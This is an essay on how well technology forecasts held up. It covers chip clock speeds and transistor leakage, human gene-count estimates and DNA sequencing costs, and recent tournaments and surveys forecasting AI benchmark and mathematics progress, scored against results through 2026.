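Supply voltage had to stop falling because of leakage through the transistor's channel. A transistor switches off when its gate is below a threshold voltage, but some current always gets through. At room temperature, this leakage grows tenfold for every 60 to 85 millivolts that designers take off the threshold, so lowering it by 0.1 volt multiplies the leakage by between 15 and 46. The 60-millivolt figure comes from the thermal energy of the electrons, so shrinking the transistor doesn't change it. The supply voltage stayed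 near 1 volt because it has to be well above the threshold for the transistor to be fast.

None of this was a secret. Dennard's 1974 paper noted that not every voltage could shrink, and Hoeneisen and Mead named heat as a limit on frequency or packing density. In 1998 Thompson and colleagues put the lowest workable threshold at 0.25 volts. But the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS, a plan by more than 800 engineers from chipmakers and their suppliers, contained these clock speeds in 2001:

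| Year | 2001 roadmap (GHz) | Intel's fastest desktop processors (GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 2003 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 2005 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | just under 4 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | a little over 4 |

In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling. Twenty years later its fastest desktop chips reached about 6 gigahertz, in short bursts. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) gives the 1999 roadmap's forecast for 2005 as 4.15 gigahertz. The 2001 update made the forecast less accurate because clock speeds had been rising unusually fast since the 1999 roadmap.

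ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) forecast slower growth in clock speed, which had been doubling with each generation. It split the doubling into two factors of 1.4, one from faster transistors and the other from doing less work in each clock cycle, and the second was nearly exhausted. Moore had used the same kind of reasoning in 1975. *System Drivers* also warned that processors built in the existing way would exceed the limit on heat more than twentyfold by the end of the forecast period.

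The forecasters' mistake was to keep assuming that transistors would get 17 percent faster each year, the historical rate. They worked out what that would require, and Kahng's tables show the threshold voltage falling from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.003 in 2013. By 2016, a transistor that was switched off would pass 1/150 as much current as one that was switched on, compared with about 1/90,000 in 2001. A reader who checked the clock forecast against those voltages had good reason to doubt it.

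Other experts extrapolated more simply. When the fastest processors ran at just over 3 gigahertz, *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems* reported a general expectation of 10 gigahertz within five years. The trend plotted in the paper, a doubling every three years, gives 9.5 gigahertz over the same period, so the forecast was little more than an extrapolation of that trend. Slides by the Intel engineer Stefan Rusu (2001) include a lower industry projection of 2.7 gigahertz for 2008, for clock signals that cross the whole chip.

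By 2006 Dennard, Cai and Kumar, in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, were projecting what would happen if transistors kept shrinking while the supply voltage stayed constant.

### Why some limits held

A limit on one component stops an indicator from improving only if nothing can replace that component. The gate needed capacitance, which many materials besides silicon dioxide could provide. Chipmakers also found an alternative when wires approached a limit. Thin wires on a chip are slow, and ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) forecast that by the end of the decade almost all wiring requirements would be "red bricks", the industry's name for requirements with no known solution. Chipmakers responded by stacking more layers of wiring, with thin wires in some and thick, fast ones in others. Markov counts four layers in 2000, all with the same wire spacing,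 and 16 in later chips, with spacings that differ by a factor of 32.

No comparable method could replace voltage reduction. Chips do work at much lower voltages, and Markov estimates that some could use a hundredth of the energy that way, but they run too slowly to help raise clock speeds. Refrigeration reduces leakage, but few buyers would accept the cost. A different kind of switch might leak less, but none was ready to replace the ordinary transistor.

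Computing as a whole did have a substitute for faster clocks, which was to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. If the work divides evenly, two cores at half the clock speed and half the voltage do as much as one at full speed. Their combined power is 2 · C · (V/2)² · (f/2), a quarter of the original. The roadmap had projected this change too, with the number of cores doubling in each generation. A forecaster tracking transistors per chip saw no break in the mid-2000s, while one tracking clock speed saw growth nearly stop. The speedup users saw was somewhere in between, because many programs consist of steps that must run one after another, and extra cores don't speed those up.

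Substitutes are hard to identify in advance. The electrical engineer James Meindl told SpaceNews that the red bricks looked serious even five years ahead, but that the industry had always needed "clever inventions that couldn't be predicted". Someone who treated every red brick as the end of progress would have been wrong most of the time. Most red bricks meant only that nobody had yet found a suitable material or process, whereas the leakage limit followed from temperature and the way transistors switch.

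### Density and cost in 2025 and 2026

Transistor density is still rising, but much more slowly than Moore's doubling every two years. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began mass production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025. The company advertises about 15 percent more transistors per unit of area than in the version it had introduced two years earlier, compared with the 100 percent increase that Moore's rate would have given.

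The trend in cost has held up less well. In 2005 the roadmap's contributors still planned for the cost of each function to keep falling by 30 percent a year, though a factory that had cost $50 million in the 1980s cost over $3 billion by then. The Google engineer Milind Shah estimated in 2023 that cost per transistor had been roughly flat since about 2012. Chipmakers keep their prices confidential, but press reports in 2025 put the price increase for TSMC's new generation anywhere from 10 to 50 percent. The new generation fits 15 percent more transistors in the same space, so each one would cost between 4 percent less and 30 percent more than before.

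In Intel's *Press Kit*, the executive Ann Kelleher is confident that Moore's law will last another decade or longer. Intel has an interest in that forecast, which relies partly on packaging, or joining several chips so that they work as one. Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell processor, designed for AI, has 208 billion transistors on two joined chips. The trend looks stronger when transistors are counted per package than per square millimetre, but buyers concerned with price would need a different measure.

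### A trend that was also a target

Moore thought his law was partly self-fulfilling, and the roadmap made that explicit. A lens maker has to know years ahead what size of detail its customers will want, and the customers can't plan a chip without knowing what the lenses will be able to do. ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) offers the industry a common reference for sharing research costs. Kahng, who chaired one of its working groups, listed "requirement" against "prediction" as one of the roadmap's built-in tensions.

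Companies also raced to beat the roadmap. Semiconductor Digest reported that they had reached the 130-nanometre generation a year ahead of the 1999 edition, and that the 2001 edition moved the expected date for 25-nanometre gates from about 2013 to 2007. In July 2005, when clock speeds had already stalled, a Texas Instruments executive called the next edition "significantly more aggressive" on several measures of size (*Chip Industry Entering New Era*, 2005). But Intel's gates were still about 35 nanometres long in 2007 and came close to 25 only around 2012, so the 1999 forecast of about 2013 was nearly right.

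The same plan also set a target for clock speed, and by 2016 the same companies had missed it by a factor of about seven. Coordination can keep an industry on schedule when a workable route exists, but it couldn't lower the voltage. The long success of the density trend is therefore weaker evidence for trend extrapolation in general than it seems, because most technologies don't have hundreds of engineers revising a shared plan to keep the trend going.

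## The count of human genes and the cost of sequencing

Biologists were estimating the number of human genes, meaning stretches of DNA with the instructions for a protein, decades before anyone could count them. The number doesn't change from year to year, so they weren't forecasting progress. But a mechanistic argument, extrapolation from samples and expert opinion gave different answers, which can now be checked against a fairly well-known figure.

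### A ceiling from harmful mutations

The mechanistic argument is called genetic load. Copying errors damage some genes in every generation, and natural selection removes the damage only when the people who carry it die early or have fewer children. A species with more genes suffers more of these losses. Sandwalk (2017), a blog on biochemistry, traces the idea to J. B. S. Haldane in the late 1930s and its modern form to a 1950 paper by the geneticist Hermann Muller.

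If each gene affects survival independently, the average fitness of a population, relative to a person with no harmful mutations, is about

w = (1 − u)^n

where n is the number of genes and u is the chance that a child has a new harmful mutation in any particular one. To keep the population steady, each couple needs about 2/w children.

Jack King and Thomas Jukes did the arithmetic in a 1969 paper that Sandwalk (2013) reprints. With 40,000 genes, they reckoned, 4 to 40 percent of eggs and sperm would carry a new harmful mutation. That implies a rate per gene of between one in a million and one in 100,000, and u is twice as high because a child has two parents. The formula then gives these family sizes:

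| Number of genes | Children per couple, low mutation rate | Children per couple, high mutation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | 2.4 | 15 |
| 1 million | 15 | about 1 billion |

Human DNA is about three billion letters long, enough for three million genes of 1,000 letters each. Even at the low mutation rate, that many genes would require about 800 children per couple, so most of the DNA can't consist of genes. The maximum number of genes is much less certain, because it varies tenfold with the mutation rate. By the early 1960s the argument pointed to about 30,000 genes, according to What's in Your Genome's *History of junk DNA*. Gallagher recounts in *Junk Worth Keeping* that the geneticist Susumu Ohno used the same reasoning in 1972 to set a limit of around 100,000. The formula also compares everyone with a perfect genome that nobody has. If people compete only with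 one another, a population can tolerate more mutations than the formula allows.

King and Jukes also used mutation rates to estimate the number of genes in fruit flies. About 1 percent of fly genomes acquired a new lethal mutation, and the rate for a single gene was about three in a million, which implied that about 3,000 genes could mutate to a lethal form. They guessed that these were a third of all the fly's genes, for a total of about 10,000. Researchers who sequenced the fly genome three decades later counted 13,601 genes.

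### Where the figure of 100,000 came from

By the 1990s the usual estimate of the number of human genes was much higher than 30,000. The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, set out to locate "the estimated 100,000 human genes" (Salzberg, 2018, *Open questions*).

*The Gene Guessing Game*, a review from 2000, describes two likely origins of this number. One is a division. If an average gene takes up 30,000 letters, three billion letters have room for 100,000 genes lying end to end. But on the two human chromosomes that researchers had finished by then, genes covered only 32.4 percent of the DNA and averaged at least 28,000 letters. Allowing for the gaps gives

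3,000,000,000 × 0.324 / 28,000 ≈ 35,000

The other origin of the 100,000 estimate is a textbook. An early edition summarised laboratory measurements as showing 20,000 to 40,000 genes and certainly no more than 100,000. Later editions gave only the 100,000 figure, so the upper limit became the estimate.

New data seemed to support it. Laboratories were sequencing short fragments of messenger RNA, the working copies that cells make of active genes, and extrapolating from these samples to the whole genome. Most estimates fell between 50,000 and 100,000 genes, according to *CHESS*, a later catalogue of human genes. *Pseudogene-derived lncRNAs* cites a 2000 estimate of 120,000. But two fragments from opposite ends of one gene can look like two genes. Collecting more fragments doesn't necessarily fix this and can add to the overcount.

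### GeneSweep

In May 2000 the bioinformatician Ewan Birney opened GeneSweep, a betting pool on the number of human genes, in a bar at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) reports that more than 460 people had entered by April 2003. Published tallies cover only some of their bets. *Who'll sweep the Gene Sweepstake?* (2003) gives a mean of 61,170 genes for 165 bets by scientists, with a range from 27,462 to 153,478. Foresight Institute's *Gene scientists bet on size of human genome* gives a mean of 62,598 for 228 bets, with a high of 200,000.

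The winner, Lee Rowen, had bet on 25,947, which is below the lowest bet in either tally. The Progress Educational Trust describes Rowen as one of a handful of entrants to go below 30,000. The latest estimate at the time was about 24,800, but NHGRI now puts the number at about 20,000. The winning bet was about 30 percent higher than that, and the mean bet was three times as high.

The mean bet probably reflects opinion in 2000 more than opinion in 2003. Cristianini and Hahn report that the price of a bet rose from $1 in 2000 to $5 in 2001 and $20 in 2002, so people had a good reason to enter early. In 2001 the first drafts of the genome lowered the estimates to between about 26,000 and 39,000 genes.

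The load argument's ceiling of 30,000 to 40,000 genes was closer to the actual count of 20,000 than the experts' average was, and much closer than the highest fragment count. This only partly supports the argument, because a ceiling only has to lie above the true number, and Ohno's 100,000 did too. The argument also applies to all DNA that a mutation can harm, including the switches that control genes, while the count of 20,000 covers only genes for proteins. Still, by 2000 the corrected division, which used chromosome data instead of mutation rates, gave a similar figure of 35,000. A bettor who noticed that two such different calculations agreed had good reason to go well below 60,000.

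### The price of a genome

Sequencing means reading the order of the letters in DNA. Here there was a trend to extrapolate, because NHGRI tracked the cost at the laboratories it funded. These are its figures for one human-sized genome:

| Date | Cost |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| January 2008 | $3.1 million |
| October 2012 | $6,600 |
| Mid-2015 | just above $4,000 |
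| Late 2015 | below $1,500 |
| May 2022 | $525 |

The last figure is still the most recent. As of July 2026, Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023), which uses the same source, ended in 2022.

Until 2007 the laboratories used a method that Frederick Sanger had developed in the 1970s. It makes copies of a piece of DNA, with some copies ending at each letter, then sorts them by length in a thin tube. A machine with 96 tubes read about 1.8 million letters a day. The new machines fixed millions of DNA fragments to a surface and read them all at once by detecting a signal as each letter attached. In 2007 one new machine could read a billion letters in two and a half days, more than 200 times the old rate. According to slides from NHGRI (2010), one old machine needs 26 years to sequence a human genome and one new machine needs about a year and a half, even though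 the new one has to read more letters.

Some of the sudden drop comes from how NHGRI compiled its figures. They are for Sanger machines up to October 2007 and for the new machines from January 2008, so a changeover that took longer in practice appears as a single step. The later figures are also for a different product, because the new machines read short pieces, which laboratories lined up against the existing human genome instead of assembling them from scratch. But short pieces require more repeated reading. NHGRI assumes that laboratories read each letter 30 times on the most common new machines, compared with six times on the old ones, so the cost of reading a letter fell by a factor five times as large as the cost of a genome did.

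From September 2001 to October 2007, the cost of sequencing a genome fell by about 35 percent a year. A forecaster who extended this trend for five years would have predicted a cost of about $850,000 for October 2012. The actual cost was $6,600, so the forecast was about 130 times too high.

The cost of sequencing fell well below even the trend's error range. Farmer and Lafond's formula, applied to the six yearly changes up to 2007, gives a 95 percent range for 2012 of roughly $140,000 to $5 million, and the real cost was about a twentieth of the lower end. Technologies that improve this fast usually do so more erratically than sequencing had up to 2007. Using their typical volatility lowers the bottom of the range to about $27,000, still four times the real cost.

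Then progress slowed. Grant's *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* reported that the cost rose between April and October 2012, the first increase since NHGRI began keeping records. From late 2015 to 2022 it fell by at most 15 percent a year. Extending the boom would have given the worst forecast. The cost fell by 75 percent a year from October 2007 to October 2012, and at that rate a genome would have cost about one cent by May 2022. That forecast is too low by a factor of 50,000, while extending the old trend from 2007 gives about $14,000 for the same date, 27 times too high.

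### Who expected the break

NHGRI, which was funding the development of new sequencing machines, expected something close to what happened. In February 2004 its *Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing* invited grant applications for two goals. The institute thought a hundredfold cut in cost, to about $100,000 a genome, might be close to the market within five years, and a ten-thousandfold cut, to about $1,000, might take as long as ten.

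According to the same document, most researchers thought the Sanger method could get only a few times cheaper, with a realistic floor of about $5 million a genome. The trend would have reached that floor in the second half of 2008. Anyone who extended the trend past that point was therefore assuming that a new method would arrive, and had no reason to think it would improve at the pace of the old one.

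The programme met its goal of a $100,000 genome on time. In September 2010 Technology Networks carried NHGRI's announcement that the programme had passed this goal the year before and that a genome now cost less than $40,000 to sequence. Under the old trend, the cost in late 2009 would have been about $3 million. Saying the programme met its goal is slightly generous, because it ultimately aimed to assemble genomes from scratch, and most of the savings came on the easier task of comparing them with a reference.

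The $1,000 genome is harder to date. In January 2014 Illumina announced a machine that could supposedly sequence a genome for that price, and the geneticist Howard Jacob declared the quest complete (Jacob (2014), in *The $1,000 Genome Is Here*). That was almost exactly ten years after the call for applications. But NHGRI's figure was still above $4,000 in mid-2015, so by that measure the forecast was too early.

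Engineers who were building the parallel machines made similar forecasts. The company 454 Life Sciences was aiming for $100,000 within three to five years, according to Bionity's *454 Life Sciences Receives $5 million NIH Grant for Ultraminiaturized Technology* (2004). In *Genomes for All* (2006), the Harvard geneticist George Church thought a $20,000 genome could come as soon as 2010. The actual cost was higher, but less than twice as high. Church argued that the remaining costs were mostly chemicals and equipment. Shrinking the reactions had already cut the volume of chemicals a billionfold, and a camera could record data far faster than molecules could drift down a tube. His laboratory had tested this approach on a bacterium and got 1,400 finished letters per dollar, compared with 150 for the best Sanger machines.

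This was a rate argument with measured inputs, much like the Wright brothers' calculations. Even Microchip Biotechnologies, which made Sanger equipment and had a grant to improve the method, told GEN (2005) that the big analysers were "nearing the end of their technological life cycle".

However, people tell the story of this programme because it succeeded. Early in the Human Genome Project, researchers had proposed two other replacements for the Sanger method, one based on mass spectrometry and the other on how matching DNA strands bind to each other. By 2004 both had achieved only limited success at sequencing. Someone who believed the advocates of those methods would have expected the cost trend to break more than ten years before it did. Some companies were also too optimistic about the parallel machines. Constans's *Beyond Sanger* reports estimates from the early 2000s that a $1,000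 genome might be five years away.

The funders were also better at predicting the cost than the technology that would achieve it. They correctly expected the hundredfold cut to come from machines that copy DNA and read each letter as it attaches. For the ten-thousandfold cut, their leading example was a nanopore, a tiny hole that a DNA strand passes through so that each letter can be identified. The 2004 grants for the $1,000 genome went mainly to nanopores and similar devices for reading single molecules, but Illumina's 2014 machine was a further development of the copying approach. Chipmakers had made the same kind of mistake when they correctly forecast that their insulators would be replaced but left the material that eventually replaced them off the list.

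In August 2007, NHGRI's *New Grants Bolster Efforts to Generate Faster* reported that several technologies with "great potential" to reach $100,000 were already on sale or would be within months. A forecaster that October could therefore have known about the machines that made the trend obsolete, even though the trend still looked intact because the cost series didn't yet include them.

### Hopes for medicine

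The purpose of cheap sequencing was to improve health care. When NHGRI awarded its first grants in October 2004, its director, Francis Collins, said that lower costs would "eventually" revolutionise the practice of medicine (NHGRI (2004)). Church expected the new machines to help make medicine truly personalised, and in 2014 Jacob wrote that "we are at the dawn of a new era in medicine".

Nobody can score these forecasts the way they can score the cost forecasts, because these don't specify how many patients would benefit or by when. Doctors use sequencing to diagnose rare diseases and to choose some cancer drugs. But in 2004 NHGRI envisioned sequencing each person's genome as part of ordinary care, and most patients in 2026 have never had theirs sequenced, although the price is about half the target.

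Price can't be the main obstacle any more, because a $1,000 genome costs about $13 a year over a 75-year life, and a $525 one costs $7. NHGRI's cost series also excludes much of what a doctor needs, namely the work of finding where a patient's DNA differs from the reference and interpreting the differences. Church wrote in 2006 that doctors would need software to pick out the ten or so variants most likely to matter for each patient. Sequencing many more people helps identify those variants, but researchers also have to follow those people's health for years, however cheap sequencing becomes.

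## Short-range AI forecasts scored against results

Since 2021 several groups have collected numerical forecasts about AI with deadlines of a few years or less, and enough of those deadlines have passed to score the forecasts. These forecasters usually gave probabilities or ranges, unlike most authors in the older archives. Experts, superforecasters and interested amateurs also answered the same questions at the same time, which makes it fairer to compare them.

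### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

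By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
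| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The table is closer to one bad miss than to four, because better language models raised all the scores together. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about one in 500 by the experts'. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, that chance would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts.

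The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 (experts) or $4.50 (superforecasters) per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

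Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. This is a good result for extrapolation, but it was partly easy to achieve because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen.

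In 2022, nobody could have extrapolated AI's progress toward olympiad gold, because AI systems had no series of scores at the contest. The first useful data point came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold.

Knowledge of the field also helped in forecasting contests that the statistician Jacob Steinhardt organised between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on another site, Hypermind, were the furthest off. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

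### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the olympiad

Two well-known writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had disagreed about the olympiad in late 2021. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, so he thought current abilities and recent rates of progress were a good guide to the next few years. Yudkowsky argued from his view of how intelligence works. He believed a small change in design can add a great deal of ability, as happened when humans evolved from earlier apes, so a record of smooth progress doesn't rule out a jump.

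In February 2022 Christiano published the probabilities he and Yudkowsky gave to AI winning a gold medal by 2025. His was below 8 percent and Yudkowsky's was above 16 percent. The gold medal favours Yudkowsky by a factor of at least two (0.16/0.08). If AI had failed, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92/0.84), so Yudkowsky had more to gain than to lose from this question.

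A factor of two is modest evidence, and both men had thought the event unlikely. Yudkowsky's mechanism explained why a jump was possible, but he had to judge for himself how likely one was by 2025. Christiano did better on a harder version of the question. He gave less than a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem by 2025, and the systems that won gold that year all failed to solve it.

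### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were far from a neutral sample. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results with the organisers:

| Question | Value at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
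|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
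| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast nearly matched the result because it combined early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30 percent below the final result, and the median afterward was about 10 percent above it.

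Some people who underestimated Cybench scores said that the tasks were hard, or that companies would avoid publishing high scores for hacking. Epoch AI thinks they would have done better to extend the existing trend. On OSWorld, forecasters with low estimates argued that the tasks needed visual skills that language models lacked, but an AI system can do many of the tasks without looking at the screen. Like several predicted limits on computer chips, this objection wrongly assumed there was only one way to do the job.

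Mechanistic reasoning could also make forecasts too high. About a quarter of the FrontierMath problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so the Epoch AI analyst thought 75 percent was a reasonable forecast for a system that could do most graduate work. But the models' successes didn't follow those levels closely, partly because the models could sometimes guess an answer without a full argument.

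Extrapolation would still have produced too low a revenue forecast, even from the right starting figure. The figure used was out of date, and the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters who explained their reasoning assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which gives $12.8 to $19.2 billion from the corrected start. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. The forecasters expected unusually fast progress, yet they underestimated sales by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three.

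The forecasters had mixed success predicting the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. Their median forecasts were a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium and a 65 percent chance that the autonomy level would, and both rose. But they put the chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons at only 30 percent, and that level rose too. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give much help to people without specialist training.

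About a third of the participants also gave 80 percent ranges. For the five benchmarks, an average of 81 percent of these ranges contained the result, very close to the intended 80 percent, but for revenue only 58 percent did. However, all the ranges for a given question were scored against the same outcome, so the 81 percent depends on five results that all reflect one year of progress in AI.

The choice of benchmarks probably favoured forecasters who expected scores to rise. Organisers tend to choose tests on which scores have started to rise and still have room to grow, because a test that every model fails completely or has already mastered makes a dull forecasting question. This leaves sceptics who think some abilities will stay out of reach with few chances to be right.

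One year of scores also couldn't show whose long-range view was better. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected them later. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, people's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100.

### Two Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. That summer the Forecasting Research Institute set up a standing panel of 339 AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Between 18 August and 15 September it asked the panel when AI would solve one of the Clay problems or substantially help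 solve one.

The median expert gave a 10 percent chance by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, according to the institute's *Wave 2* report (2025). Superforecasters gave similar numbers. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 50 percent for 2030 and another quarter giving 10 percent or less.

A simple base rate gives nearly the same answer for the earlier dates. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year, and at a constant rate the chance of at least one more solution within t years is

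P = 1 − e^(−0.04t)

This comes to about 9 percent by the end of 2027, 19 percent by 2030 and 46 percent by 2040. It counts solutions by anybody, so applying it to AI means assuming that AI would play a large part in whatever mathematicians solved next. The median expert expected that, until 2030, problems would be solved at about the same pace as before AI could do serious mathematics.

Experts with low forecasts often explicitly used this base rate. Others gave mechanistic reasons. One wrote that a "pattern matching paradigm doesn't extend to the deep creativity required", and several thought the problems would need "entirely new architectures". A specialist argued that current AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from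 saying anything serious about these problems.

The experts with high forecasts pointed to the olympiad gold and to rising scores on FrontierMath. Those trends were real, but nobody knew what benchmark score would correspond to solving a Millennium problem. Similarly, forecasters of flight did not know how light an engine had to be.

The other main reason for a high forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Journalists later identified it as the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

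OpenAI announced a solution to that problem on 8 September 2026, 20 months after Hassabis's remark. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents, working under the company's mathematicians, found that the equations can "blow up", meaning that a smooth fluid can develop a point where they break down. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, using its GPT-6 Astra model. Hassabis was right about the problem and nearly right about the date, but a different company solved it.

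The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with the help of Anthropic's model Claude and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

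There had been little sign of this in August. Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis. Claude had, however, improved on a long-standing result by raising the proven minimum share of the relevant numbers that obey the hypothesis. A forecaster might have taken this as evidence that the full proof was still far off, or that the systems were improving fast.

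At the old rate of one solution in 25 years, the chance of two or more within 15 months of the survey was about one in 800. The base rate had clearly stopped applying. The mechanistic objections did no better as forecasts, though they aren't entirely refuted as explanations. OpenAI hasn't released the model it used, so outsiders can't tell how far its design departs from the systems the experts had in mind. People also guided the work in both cases. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that mathematicians and AI models produced the Navier–Stokes result together. But the panel's question allowed for human involvement, so this guidance doesn't justify the low forecasts.

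### How the prize rules affect the score

These forecasts don't yet have an official score. The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a solution for the prize only after an approved outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the institute recognised the importance of the Riemann proof but said a computer check isn't enough, because mathematicians also have to understand the proof.

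The superforecaster Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the two-year rule led him to give 2 percent for 2027. He gave 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040, largely because he took Hassabis's remark seriously. Other forecasters who gave low probabilities also relied on the rule, and some thought it made even 2030 almost impossible.

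The panel's wording is looser, though. It requires a credible report from the Clay Institute that somebody has found a solution, and agreement by a majority of five specialists that AI's contribution was original, important and probably indispensable. It doesn't require the institute to award the prize, so OpenAI's decision not to claim the money may not matter, and the 2027 question could still resolve either way. For 2030, even the strict reading leaves enough time if a journal publishes one of the proofs by 2028.

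The choice of reading matters a great deal for the 2027 forecast. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Mayland's 2 percent would score 0.0004 if the question resolves "no" and 0.96 if it resolves "yes". Neither score would be much evidence of how well he understands AI, since he was forecasting the behaviour of a prize committee. His 40 percent for 2030 is more informative. If that question resolves "yes", he will score 0.36 and the median expert 0.64.

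### Other forecasts by the same panel

The panel's programming forecasts have also been too low. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

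The test had only 15 problems, so the 33 percent score that sounds like five years of progress in a few weeks means five correct answers. A commenter pointed out that earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, though no single model had solved more than one. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number solved by at least one AI system from three to five. The experts' forecasts were still too low, but by less than the 33 percent score suggests.

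In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

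### Ajeya Cotra's ten tasks

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Biological Anchors* and came third in the AI Digest survey, made ten forecasts in January 2026 about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five fields she chose a task that she thought had about an 80 percent chance and a harder one with about a 20 percent chance. She scored them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models:

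| Field | 80 percent task | August status | 20 percent task | August status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not yet, but on track | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not yet |
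| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make a much longer or better game | Not met |
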